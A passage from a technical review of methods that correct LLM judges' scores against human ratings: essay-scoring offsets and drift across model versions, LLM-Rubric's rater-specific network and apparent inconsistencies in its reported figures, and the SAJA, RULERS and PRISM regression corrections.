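Going from 10 essays to 100 barely improves the RMSE. Ten are nearly enough for scoring a single student, because the other disagreements are much larger than the error in the offset. But that error moves every student's score in the same direction. With 10 essays, a whole class could end up 100 points too high or too low, which would matter a great deal for an average or a pass rate.

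Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, asked how many essays it takes to show that an offset exists. They started with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% interval for the average gap excluded zero. The median number needed was 5 or 10, depending on the dataset, but it took 1,460 essays for one judge that scored only 0.05 points too low on a six-point scale.

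These low medians are a poor guide to how large a calibration set needs to be. Checking the interval after every few essays and stopping the first time it excludes zero means that some of these results are likely due to chance. An interval that excludes zero can also be far too wide to use for correction.

Each criterion also needs its own offset. On essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points too low but cohesion only 0.12 too low. Across the six criteria, its scores averaged 0.66 points too low. Adding 0.66 to every score would leave grammar 0.38 points too low and make cohesion 0.54 too high.

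### When an offset stops being valid

Rewording a rubric can change a judge's severity. Kucia and colleagues got the cohesion figure of −0.12 from a prompt that only named the criteria, and −0.55 when the prompt included the full rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the judges kept much the same order of severity in Portuguese but not in English.

The judges' severity also shifted between the Portuguese and the English essays, by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The two sets of essays differed in language, genre and scale, so the cause is unclear. The audit covered only student essays, so its offsets are weak evidence of how severely the same judges would score a chatbot's answers.

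A new version of the judge can undo a correction even if the rubric and texts stay the same. All five changes Sunkavalli looked at shifted the Portuguese scores by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

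If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even with no change in the essays. Fitting a separate offset for each version on the same 100 essays removed this false decline on average, but any one school could still have an error of up to about 13 points in either direction. All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so a change in how it served a model could account for part of a shift.

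Weighted kappa changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same when severity shifted. Monitoring severity directly is still more efficient, and it shows whether scores have become harsher or more lenient.

Measuring the shift between two versions of a judge takes no new human scores. Both versions score the same essays, and the average difference between their scores is the shift. Two versions of a judge also disagree with each other less than a judge disagrees with people, so fewer essays are needed. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift between the Opus versions needed about 100. This method requires access to the old version, and the platform cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

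## LLM-Rubric: predicting each rater's scores from all the criteria at once

The offsets in the essay audit move a judge's scores toward the average human score, but a correction that suits a generous rater makes the judge too lenient for a severe one. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, trained a small neural network to predict how each rater would answer every question in a rubric. Its predictions of overall satisfaction with a chatbot correlated better with people's ratings than the judge's own scores did. The size of the improvement is in doubt, because the published error figures and correlations can't both be right.

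### Nine questions and a probability for each answer

The Microsoft researchers wanted to predict users' satisfaction with a chatbot that answers questions about Azure, the company's cloud platform. They wrote one question about overall satisfaction and eight about separate criteria.

| Question | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied the user would be overall |
| Naturalness | Whether an intelligent person could have written the chatbot's turns |
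| Grounding sources | How many of the user's questions the references could answer |
| Citation presence | How many of the chatbot's claims have a citation |
| Citation suitability | How many citations support the claims |
| Citation optimality | Whether better sources were available |
| Redundancy | How free the chatbot's turns are of repetition and needless detail |
| Conciseness | How many of the responses could have been shorter |
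| Efficiency | Whether the conversation had the right number of turns |

All the questions have answers numbered 1 to 4 except the one on efficiency, which has three. Those three are numbered out of order, with 1 meaning too many turns, 2 too few and 3 a reasonable number.

The judge, GPT-3.5, received each question in a separate request. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could record the probability of each possible answer as well as the one the judge would write. For the question about conciseness, these probabilities might be 0.10 for a 1, 0.15 for a 2, 0.60 for a 3 and 0.15 for a 4. If a conversation had no references, the researchers skipped the four citation questions and entered zeros.

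This gives 35 probabilities for each conversation. Recording the answers separately also avoids the problem with the efficiency scale, because the network can treat "too few turns" as its own category instead of a score halfway between the other two.

### A network with weights for each rater

The network converts the 35 probabilities, written x, into a prediction for rater a in three steps:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)·[1; x])

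z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)·[1; z₁])

p̂ₐ(answers to question i) = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)·[1; z₂])

Each W and V is a table of weights. All raters share the weights without a superscript, while those with a superscript a are specific to rater a. The extra 1 lets the network add a constant. σ is a nonlinear function. Without it, the first two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum. Softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

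Suppose one rater dislikes long answers and another gives nearly everything a 3. The first rater's weights can make poor conciseness lower predicted satisfaction more than it does for other raters. The second rater's constants can raise the probability of a 3 whatever the judge's answers are. An offset could correct for a rater who is just harsher than others, but not for one who cares about different things.

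Every prediction uses the judge's answers to all nine questions. If GPT-3.5 is bad at detecting redundancy, for example, its answers on conciseness and naturalness may still help predict how a rater will score redundancy.

This flexibility makes it easier for the network to fit the training ratings too closely. Even with the smallest layers the researchers tried, the network has several hundred weights for each rater, and the average rater scored only 31 of the training conversations. To limit this overfitting, the researchers stopped training early.

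### Training and the predicted score

Training looks for the weights that give the raters' actual answers the highest probability:

maximize Σ log p̂ₐ(yᵢᵃ | T, Qᵢ)

The sum runs over every recorded answer, where yᵢᵃ is rater a's answer to question Qᵢ about text T. If the network gave the actual answer a probability of 0.5, that answer adds −0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.05 it adds −3.0, so confident mistakes lower the sum much more.

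The network is first trained to predict all nine answers, which gives it about nine times as many examples as satisfaction alone would. It is then trained further on only the satisfaction answers, since satisfaction is what the researchers most wanted to predict.

To get a single score, they take the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

predicted score = Σ y·p̂ₐ(y)

If the answers 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted score is their weighted average, 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.8. This average has the smallest expected squared error if the probabilities are right. In pilot tests, predicting the whole distribution first worked slightly better than training a network to output the score directly.

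### The conversations and the raters

The training data came from conversations on 50 topics taken from real search queries about Azure. Five chatbot set-ups each produced one conversation per topic, with GPT-3.5 generating both the user's and the chatbot's turns. The set-ups differed mainly in whether and how the chatbot could look up web pages. Three raters, drawn at random from 24 professional annotators, scored each of the 250 conversations. In nine of the 750 questionnaires, the rater said that the text wasn't a conversation, which left 741.

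For the test data, 13 of the same raters talked to three of the chatbot set-ups and then scored their own conversations. This produced 223 conversations, about 17 per rater. The satisfaction ratings are therefore first-hand, but only one person scored each conversation.

The table shows the results for satisfaction on these real conversations. The second and third rows are the uncorrected judge.

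| Prediction | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The training average for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's most likely answer | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's probability-weighted score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Network given only the satisfaction question | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric, with all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

GPT-3.5's own score had a higher error than giving every conversation the same score. FActScore, the claim-checking method that did well on SummEval's consistency ratings, reached a correlation of only 0.216 here, so the share of accurate sentences is a weak predictor of these users' satisfaction.

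Some of the judge's large errors on the separate criteria came from scoring too harshly. On redundancy, GPT-3.5 had an RMSE of 1.73, and people's average score was about 3.5. Giving every conversation a 4 would have produced an RMSE of about 0.9, so GPT-3.5 must have scored many conversations far too low. Giving every conversation the average human score would have reduced the RMSE to about 0.7 without using any information about the individual conversations.

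### Two figures that conflict

The regression-line formula from the essay audit gives a quick check on these results. If the human scores have a standard deviation of s and correlate with the predictions at r, the best straight-line correction leaves an RMSE of s·√(1 − r²). The uncorrected predictions can't have a lower RMSE than this, because leaving them alone is equivalent to a straight-line correction that multiplies by one and adds zero.

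On the synthetic conversations s is about 0.82. On the real ones, the published figures for the three chatbot set-ups combine to about 0.80.

| | Correlation | Lowest possible RMSE | Reported RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, satisfaction question only | 0.198 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic, LLM-Rubric | 0.401 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Real, satisfaction question only | 0.211 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Real, LLM-Rubric | 0.350 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

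The network given only the satisfaction question is right at the limit, as a well-fitted correction should be. LLM-Rubric is far below it. Its RMSE of 0.396 on the synthetic conversations would require a correlation of at least 0.88.

Hashemi and colleagues' main claim, which they base on the RMSE, is that LLM-Rubric explains about three-quarters of the variance in satisfaction ratings. But a correlation of 0.40 means that it explains at most 16%.

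The researchers seem to have calculated the correlation across all the data, rather than separately for each rater and then averaged. Averaging by rater could explain the results, because a network that knew how generous each rater was could have a low overall error and still be poor at ranking any one rater's conversations. But for the numbers to fit, differences between the raters' average scores would have to make up about 72% of the variance. In that case, the network with only the satisfaction question, which also has weights for each rater, could have learned those averages and reached an RMSE of about 0.43, but its actual RMSE was 0.80. The researchers also describe the correlation as a test of how well the predictions rank pairs of text and rater, which suggests pooling.

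LLM-Rubric's RMSE is also below the limit on each of the other eight questions. On three of the citation questions, even the uncorrected judge's RMSE is too low, by 0.05 to 0.09 points, so the network may not be the only cause. Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the gap.

Later work supports the correlations. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler correction on the same dataset and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.31 and a Spearman correlation of 0.37 for LLM-Rubric, but no RMSE. If a correlation of about 0.35 is right, the best possible RMSE on the real conversations would be 0.75, compared with 0.80 for giving every conversation the average score. LLM-Rubric would still be better than the raw judge, but a weak predictor of any one person's satisfaction.

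On the synthetic conversations, LLM-Rubric also did well on calibration in the narrower, probabilistic sense. This doesn't show that it predicts individual scores well, because a forecaster who knew only how often each rater used each score would also be well calibrated.

### Which parts of the method helped

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how each removal changed the results on the real conversations. Given the problem with the RMSEs, the correlations are safer to rely on.

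| Version | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLM-Rubric | 0.350 | 0.422 |
| No second training phase | 0.249 | 0.493 |
| No first training phase | 0.226 | 0.525 |
| No rater-specific weights | 0.198 | 0.601 |
| Without satisfaction | 0.287 | 0.554 |
| Without naturalness | 0.313 | 0.463 |
| Without grounding sources | 0.279 | 0.471 |
| Without citation presence | 0.075 | 0.573 |
| Without citation suitability | 0.311 | 0.497 |
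| Without citation optimality | 0.192 | 0.506 |
| Without redundancy | 0.348 | 0.424 |
| Without conciseness | 0.254 | 0.532 |
| Without efficiency | 0.161 | 0.510 |

Removing the rater-specific weights hurt performance more than removing either training phase. Redundancy was the only question whose removal made no difference. GPT-3.5's answers to it had almost no correlation with people's (0.03), so they contained little useful information.

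The other rows are harder to interpret. Without the question on citation presence, the network used eight questions and reached a correlation of 0.075. It reached 0.211 with the satisfaction question alone. Seven additional questions shouldn't make a prediction worse, so either the training is unstable or chance plays a large part. With 223 conversations, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.23 to 0.46. A rubric writer can't use these figures to judge how much each criterion matters to users.

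The citation questions may also have helped, independently of the judge, by identifying conversations from one of the five chatbot set-ups. This set-up had no access to sources, so its conversations have zeros for all four citation questions, and the network could use those zeros to recognize them. On the synthetic conversations, raters gave this set-up an average of 2.3 for satisfaction, while the other four averaged between 2.9 and 3.1. Knowing only whether a conversation came from this set-up would give a correlation of about 0.3 with satisfaction, compared with LLM-Rubric's 0.40. On the real conversations, the set-ups differed much less, and the same information would give a correlation of only about 0.08. LLM-Rubric's correlation of 0.35 on the real conversations is therefore more convincing, even though it is lower.

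### The oracle test

LLM-Rubric could fail because the judge answers the eight criterion questions badly, or because even good answers wouldn't determine satisfaction. To find out which, the researchers tested a version they call the oracle, which also receives the rater's own answers to the eight questions when predicting that rater's satisfaction score.

On the real conversations the correlation rose from 0.350 to 0.717. In terms of variance explained, that is a rise from about 12% to 51%. Without the judge's probabilities the correlation was 0.625, so the rater's own answers did most of the work. (The oracle's reported RMSE, 0.289, is also below the limit, which would be about 0.56.)

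Hashemi and colleagues suggest that future work could improve the judge's predictions of people's answers to the criterion questions. Taken at face value, the test shows that the eight questions cover roughly half of what makes these users satisfied, and that GPT-3.5 misses most of that half when it evaluates the conversations.

But halo could raise the oracle's correlation, because the same person gave all nine answers about a conversation in one questionnaire. No judge could have this advantage, since even a perfect reading of the conversation wouldn't reveal the halo. The researchers cite Xiao and colleagues' finding that one person's ratings of two different attributes can agree more closely than two people's ratings of the same attribute, but they did not check their own raters for this.

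Another version of the oracle used the answers of the other people who had scored the same conversation, without rater-specific weights. This was possible only for the synthetic conversations, where its correlation was 0.362, compared with 0.611 for the full oracle and 0.401 for LLM-Rubric. Adjusting its output to each rater's use of the scale raised the correlation to 0.482. So even a judge that reproduced other people's criterion answers exactly might improve the prediction only modestly. Much of the full oracle's gain comes from knowing how the particular rater saw the particular conversation.

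The oracle also helps separate differences in how raters use the scale from differences in what they care about. On the real conversations, removing the rater-specific weights lowered its correlation from 0.717 to 0.582. The researchers then fitted a separate curve for each rater that could stretch or shift the predicted scores but never reverse their order, which raised the correlation to 0.650. By this measure, differences in scale use account for about half of the benefit of rater-specific weights, and differences in what raters care about account for the rest.

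### When the rater is new or unknown

All 13 people in the real test had also scored training conversations. The 0.350 therefore measures how well LLM-Rubric predicts scores on new conversations from raters it already has data on. The researchers did not test it on new raters.

For a new rater, the network could use only the shared weights. The closest evidence is the version trained without rater-specific weights, which had a correlation of 0.198, only slightly above the raw judge's 0.143. A new rater could also score some conversations first. A few might be enough, because the learning curves show reasonably good performance with a fifth of the training ratings, or about six per rater. However, every rater in those curves had the same small amount of data, which isn't quite the same as adding one person to a trained network.

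Often there is no particular rater to predict, as when a company comparing two chatbots wants to know how users in general will respond. Hashemi and colleagues suggest predicting the scores of a fixed group of trusted raters and averaging them. This assumes that the group resembles the people whose opinions matter. Professional annotators may not resemble the chatbot's customers, and averaging the predicted scores of 24 annotators doesn't make the group more representative.

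Averaging the predictions removes most of the differences between raters, but rater-specific weights can still make the training data easier to interpret. Suppose the judge rates a conversation poorly on every criterion, but the three people who scored it gave it 4, 4 and 3. A network that ignores who they were has to learn that poor ratings from the judge can go with high satisfaction. If all three usually give high scores, a network with rater-specific weights can attribute the high scores to them and still predict low scores from everyone else.

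Researchers could easily test whether this works by training both kinds of network on the synthetic conversations, averaging each network's predictions over raters, and comparing those averages with the average human scores for new conversations. The published tests cover only predictions for individual raters.

### Should researchers model disagreement or average it away?

Hashemi and colleagues agree with an earlier paper that disagreement is "not noise but signal." They argue that reasonable people can disagree about a text by liking different things, weighing the same things differently, or expressing the same opinion with different numbers. Averaging their ratings discards all three kinds of disagreement.

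Other researchers filter out disagreement between raters. *HelpSteer2* dropped prompts whose helpfulness ratings differed too much, and *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) kept only ratings of stories and summaries whose standard deviation across raters was below 1.0, treating these as reliable. This filtering removes careless ratings, but it also removes texts on which careful people differ, so a judge that does well on the remaining texts may do worse on an ordinary sample.

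Averaging can also make a judge look better than it is. If each rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, two raters correlate with each other at 0.5, but one rater correlates with the average of three others at √(0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.61. A judge that correlates with that average at 0.55 would seem to beat people if compared with the 0.5 between two raters, even though it falls short of the 0.61 a person reaches against the same average. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) avoids this problem by holding out one rater and comparing both the judge and that person with the other two. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often appear to match or surpass people when compared on pooled labels. With a matched human baseline and controls for how the disputed items were selected, people did better overall on all three benchmarks it examined.

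The better approach depends on what the scores are for. A student's mark shouldn't depend on who grades the essay, so differences in severity between graders are errors to remove. A satisfaction score describes one user's own experience, so two users who disagree about a long answer may both be right. Hashemi and colleagues give an example from legal work, where lawyers might want to review any document that at least one experienced colleague would consider relevant. Finding those documents requires predicting each colleague's score and taking the highest, which can't be worked out from an average.

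Even where personal differences are legitimate, some disagreement between raters is noise. In the LLM-Rubric dataset, Kola and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.070 between the scores of two people who rated the same conversation. They describe SAJA's correlation of 0.27 as higher than the human ceiling, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a correlation between two raters includes the noise of both. If 0.07 is the reliability of one rating, an error-free prediction of what raters have in common would correlate with a single rating at √0.07 ≈ 0.26. The low scores for the set-up without sources suggest a slightly higher reliability of about 0.1, which would put the ceiling at about 0.32.

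A prediction can exceed this ceiling only by capturing something specific to the rater. LLM-Rubric's 0.401 on the synthetic conversations exceeds it, but the 0.31 that Kola and colleagues report does not. The stronger evidence for stable personal differences is the drop from 0.350 to 0.198 on the real conversations when the rater-specific weights were removed. Having the same people score the same conversations again a few weeks later would show how much of the remaining disagreement is stable preference and how much is inconsistency. Without repeat ratings, it remains possible that a network with hundreds of weights per person could partly be learning chance patterns in 31 conversations.

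### Newer judges and later tests

GPT-3.5 was already an old model when Hashemi and colleagues first presented LLM-Rubric in August 2024, and the correlation between its answers and people's was 0.35 or less on every question. A better judge might need less correction, or its answers might give the network more information to predict from.

The little evidence there is shows no such gain. Kola and colleagues fitted corrections to a judge's most likely answers, without the other probabilities. The rank correlation with satisfaction was 0.28 both when the answers came from separate requests (apparently GPT-3.5's original answers) and when GPT-4.1 answered all the questions in one request. They also divided the conversations into good (3 or 4) and bad (1 or 2). After correction, GPT-4.1 ranked a randomly chosen good conversation above a bad one 61% of the time and a much smaller Qwen model did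 so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Raters agree so little on this dataset that a judge that reads the conversations better can improve the predictions only slightly. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a current model. A fairer test would use a recent judge and texts on which people agree more. *LLMRubric*, an unfinished software package from argolab, adapts the method to human ratings of stories and tries to select the most useful questions for each text, but its documentation reports no results.

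The nine separate requests are also expensive. Kola and colleagues put the cost of scoring a million texts averaging 500 tokens (word fragments) at $11,340, compared with $2,340 if the judge answers all the questions about a text in one request.

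## SAJA, RULERS and PRISM: small statistical models that correct a judge's scores

LLM-Rubric's network has hundreds of weights for each rater. SAJA, RULERS and PRISM, three methods from 2026, fit much smaller models that predict one human score for each text and don't model individual raters. The methods differ mainly in their models' inputs. SAJA uses the judge's scores on several criteria, RULERS uses the results of a checklist, and PRISM uses the changes in an overall score when the judge's instructions change.

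### A regression from two criterion scores

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on correctness and coherence, and we want to predict a person's overall score on the same scale. The simplest model is a weighted sum plus a constant:

predicted score = a + b·correctness + d·coherence

Least squares chooses the a, b and d that minimize the sum of squared errors on the human-rated answers. Suppose we have only three human-rated answers. The judge gives the first a 2 for both correctness and coherence, the second a 3 for both, and the third a 4 for correctness and a 3 for coherence. The rater gives the first answer a 2 and the second a 3. The table shows what happens for three possible ratings of the third answer. The predictions are for a new answer that the judge gives a 4 for correctness and a 1 for coherence.

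| Rating of the third answer | Least-squares formula | Prediction | Prediction with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | coherence | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | correctness | 4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2 × correctness − coherence | 7 | 3.8 |

Each formula fits its three answers perfectly. But changing one rating by one point switches the formula from coherence alone to correctness alone, and changing it by another point makes the formula predict 7 on a five-point scale. This is overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its few examples and so predicts new texts badly. The judge's two scores are also nearly the same, differing only on the third answer. Halo makes this problem worse by pushing a judge's criterion scores closer together.

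Ridge regression limits overfitting by penalizing large weights. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ·(b² + d²), where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. With λ = 1, the predictions in the last column vary by 1.3 points instead of 6, although the formula no longer fits the three answers exactly.

More human-rated texts also help. For least squares with k inputs and n texts, the RMSE on new texts is larger than the lowest RMSE those inputs allow, by a factor of about

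√[(1 + 1/n)·(n − 2) / (n − k − 2)]

This assumes that the inputs are roughly normally distributed and the noise is even. The table gives the resulting increase in RMSE.

| Inputs | 10 texts | 50 texts | 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| 7 | 197% | 9% | 2% |
| 28 | no unique fit | 56% | 8% |
| 44 | no unique fit | 250% | 14% |

Extra criteria can therefore make predictions worse even if each contains some useful information. With 50 texts, going from 2 inputs to 28 improves predictions only if the extra inputs would otherwise reduce the error by more than a third. Ridge regression lowers these penalties but doesn't remove them.

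### SAJA: one call and several scores

Kola and colleagues at Microsoft designed SAJA for commercial judges that return text but no probabilities. The judge receives each text once, with a fixed rubric, and returns scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety and engagement, plus an overall score. People rate some of the texts, typically 100 to 500. A small model then learns to predict the human score from the judge's seven scores.

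The researchers tried several small models, including ridge regression and random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts texts into groups with rules such as "accuracy above 3" and predicts that a text will get the average human score of its group. The researchers also tested a more detailed rubric, which splits criteria such as accuracy into narrower ones such as factual correctness and logical consistency.

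On SummEval, the model was trained on 80% of the data and tested on 304 summaries. The judge was GPT-4.1, and the SAJA results below use XGBoost, another method based on decision trees.

| Score | Spearman correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Overall score, corrected with a rising curve | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SAJA, seven scores | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| SAJA, detailed rubric | 0.74 | 0.42 |

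Correcting the overall score removed most of the error but left the rank correlation at 0.60, because a curve that only rises can't reverse the order of two summaries. Using the criterion scores improved the ranking and reduced the RMSE slightly further. Ridge regression matched XGBoost with the detailed rubric, so the gain didn't depend on a complicated model. Training on about a fifth of the data worked nearly as well as training on all of it, with a Pearson correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.81.

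Kola and colleagues say that SAJA reaches 97.6% of the human ceiling. Their ceiling of 0.758 is the average correlation between one expert and the mean of the other two. This measures how well a person does, and a judge could exceed it. Two experts correlate at 0.634, so by the Spearman–Brown formula an error-free judge could reach about 0.92.

The results on MT-Bench are less stable. The model used the judge's scores for two answers to predict which one a person preferred. Accuracy rose from 78% for the uncorrected judge to 86% with the detailed rubric and a linear classifier. Of the other five models with that rubric, one reached 80% and the other four were between 62% and 75%. With the seven-score rubric, all six models did worse than the uncorrected judge. The researchers describe choosing models on the training data, but the 86% depends so heavily on the choice of model that it may not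 carry over to other data.

SAJA also needed more labels on MT-Bench. With a fifth of the available labels, it ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With all of them it reached 82%, but a correction based only on the difference between the two overall scores reached 88%. MT-Bench has about 2,600 human judgments, but they cover only 80 questions, so they amount to fewer than 2,600 independent examples. The advice to collect 100 to 500 labels fits SummEval much better than MT-Bench.

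SAJA can recover some of what it loses by not using the judge's probabilities if it also uses the judge's second most likely answer to each question. On LLM-Rubric's conversations, this raised the rank correlation with satisfaction from 0.28 to 0.36, almost the same as with the full set of probabilities. A prompt could ask the judge for its top two answers, but the researchers took them from the existing probabilities, so they did not test whether a judge can report its second choice accurately.

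### RULERS: a fixed checklist with quotations

A judge may interpret a rubric a little differently each time. RULERS, the method Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, addresses this by having a language model turn the rubric into a checklist once and using that checklist for every text. The method has three stages.

In the first stage, the model writes 20 checklist items and groups them under three or four traits, such as organization or use of evidence. It also specifies what kind of quotation each item needs.

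In the second stage, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text to support its mark. A program checks that the quoted words appear where the judge says they do. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the mark. The program then converts the marks for each trait into a score. If five items get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, they earn 6 of 10 possible points, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

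The third stage fits a ridge regression to 200 human-rated texts. For student essays, its inputs are four trait scores, the essay's length, two measures of the judge's confidence and a marker for ties. The regression also includes the square of each input and the product of each pair, for a total of 44 terms. A final step stretches the predictions to match the distribution of the human scores, as the equipercentile map does in the essay audit.

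That map increased RMSE in the essay audit, but it can raise weighted kappa. If a regression's predictions correlate at r with the human scores, weighted kappa is 2r²/(1 + r²) before the map stretches them and r afterward. At r = 0.7, the map raises kappa from 0.66 to 0.70 but increases RMSE by 8%. Removing the map from RULERS lowered kappa on one essay dataset from 0.71 to 0.66, close to what the formulas predict. Leaving it out is better for a researcher who cares about the error on individual essays.

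Removing the fixed checklist or the quotations lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. Most of these drops are within about two standard errors, so the evidence that either part improves agreement is weak. The quotations still let a person check why an essay got its score.

### RULERS's control experiment

In the main comparison, only RULERS used human-rated texts, 200 in all. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment that applied the same regression and stretch to the other methods' final scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives weighted kappa for RULERS, for a plain overall score and for CheckEval, an earlier checklist method.

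| Dataset | Test texts | Plain score | Plain score, corrected | CheckEval, corrected | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, student essays | 7,421 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 1,979 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| SummHF, summaries | 1,038 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| WebNLG, texts generated from data | 611 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Correction improved the plain score on all four datasets. It accounts for about a third of RULERS's advantage over the plain score on the two essay datasets and a little over half on the other two. On SummHF, the remaining difference is about one standard error. But on ASAP 2.0, correction lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.50 for a method that scores each trait separately.

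Hong and colleagues conclude that correction works best when the original scores are already informative. Their reasoning is sound and fits the essay audit. Correcting a single score mainly fixes its level and spread, while improving the ranking requires better inputs.

But the control doesn't show that the checklist supplied the better inputs, because RULERS's regression received eight inputs on the essays, including length, while every other method's received only one. On Rangel and Davalos's American school essays, length alone reached a weighted kappa of 0.69, not far below RULERS's 0.71 on ASAP 2.0.

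Another result suggests that length matters. Across four judges, the plain score's kappa on ASAP 2.0 ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, but RULERS's was between 0.68 and 0.72 for all of them. Such different judges would get similar results if the regression relied heavily on essay length, which is the same for every judge. A fairer control would include essay length in the other methods' regressions too. For the method that produces trait scores, it would also use all of those scores instead of only the final score. Running RULERS without length would also help.

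The control also shows that a larger correction model needs more human-rated texts. On SummHF with 50 such texts, RULERS had a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.36 for the corrected plain score. Its kappa was still lower with 100 texts and about equal with 150. On ASAP 2.0, the corrected plain score was as good with 50 texts as with 200, because its regression has only two terms besides the constant.

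### PRISM: changing the instructions, not the text

*PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) asks the judge only for overall scores. After scoring a text, the judge scores the same text again with an instruction to give some attribute more weight than usual, and then again with an instruction to give it less. Yamamoto and Kuroki call these instructions probes.

One of their examples is a one-line summary of a news article about a football coach's job. The judge gave it 6 out of 10. It lowered the score to 5 when told to give more weight to how much of the article's important content the summary included, and raised it to 7 when told to give this less weight.

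PRISM records two responses for each attribute, both arranged so that they show the effect of adding weight. Here they are 5 − 6 = −1 and 6 − 7 = −1. With eight attributes there are 16 responses, r₁ to r₁₆, and the corrected score is

corrected score = plain score − (β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + β₁₆r₁₆)

Ridge regression on human-rated texts finds the β values. If both coverage weights were 0.3 and the others were zero, the summary's score would rise from 6 to 6.6. Positive coverage weights would mean that coverage affects the judge's scores more than it affects people's, so the correction reduces that effect.

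The penalty applies only to the β values, so a very strong penalty removes the correction and leaves the plain score. Ridge regression in RULERS doesn't do this, because its penalty also shrinks the weights on the judge's own scores.

Yamamoto and Kuroki compared PRISM with SAJA on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories. They used about 80% of the data for fitting and the rest for testing, rotating the split until they had tested every text. The table shows two of their four judges. Jev is a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers, and Sol is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are Spearman correlations, computed within each group of texts written for the same article or story prompt.

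| Method | SummEval, Jev | SummEval, Sol | HANNA, Jev | HANNA, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain overall score | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| SAJA, broad rubric | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.524 | 0.443 |
| SAJA, detailed rubric | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.549 | 0.528 |
| G-Eval | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |

PRISM improved significantly on the plain score in all four columns but was the best method only on HANNA with Jev. SAJA's detailed rubric beat the plain score with all four judges on both datasets, while its broad rubric did so in only four of the eight combinations of judge and dataset.

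G-Eval scores each of the dataset's own criteria separately, and Yamamoto and Kuroki averaged those scores with equal weights. This method uses no human ratings, yet with Sol it did better than any of the corrections fitted to around 1,000 rated texts, because it matches how the human scores were put together. On both datasets, the human scores are averages over the same criteria, four on SummEval and six on HANNA. HANNA's criteria include surprise and empathy, which a judge asked only for overall quality may hardly consider.

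PRISM's probes don't need to match the criteria. With Jev on SummEval, eight probes about style, such as length and repetition, gave a correlation of 0.710, and eight about quality gave 0.705. But the fitted weights for accuracy had opposite signs for Jev and Sol, so a correction fitted to one judge shouldn't be used for another.

PRISM also needs a fine scale. On HANNA, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored from 1 to 10, 81% of the responses to probes were zero, and the corrected scores did slightly worse than the plain ones (0.430 compared with 0.445). On a scale from 0 to 100, the corrected scores did better (0.483 compared with 0.432). PRISM's extra questions also raise the cost. For SummEval, Jev answered 38 scoring questions about each summary, and the comparison with SAJA did not give the methods equal budgets.

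### Tasks where the plain score won

Yamamoto and Kuroki also tested Jev on four other tasks, where the plain score beat both versions of SAJA. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of answers in the same order as people did or, for JudgeBench, ranked the correct answer higher. The last row comes from a separate test on HANNA that used less data for fitting.

| Task | Score to predict | Texts for fitting | Plain score | SAJA, broad | SAJA, detailed | PRISM |
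|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Overall rating of a reply | 156 | 83.5% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | 502 | 73.9% | 66.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% |
| MT-Bench | Preference | 474 | 81.8% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
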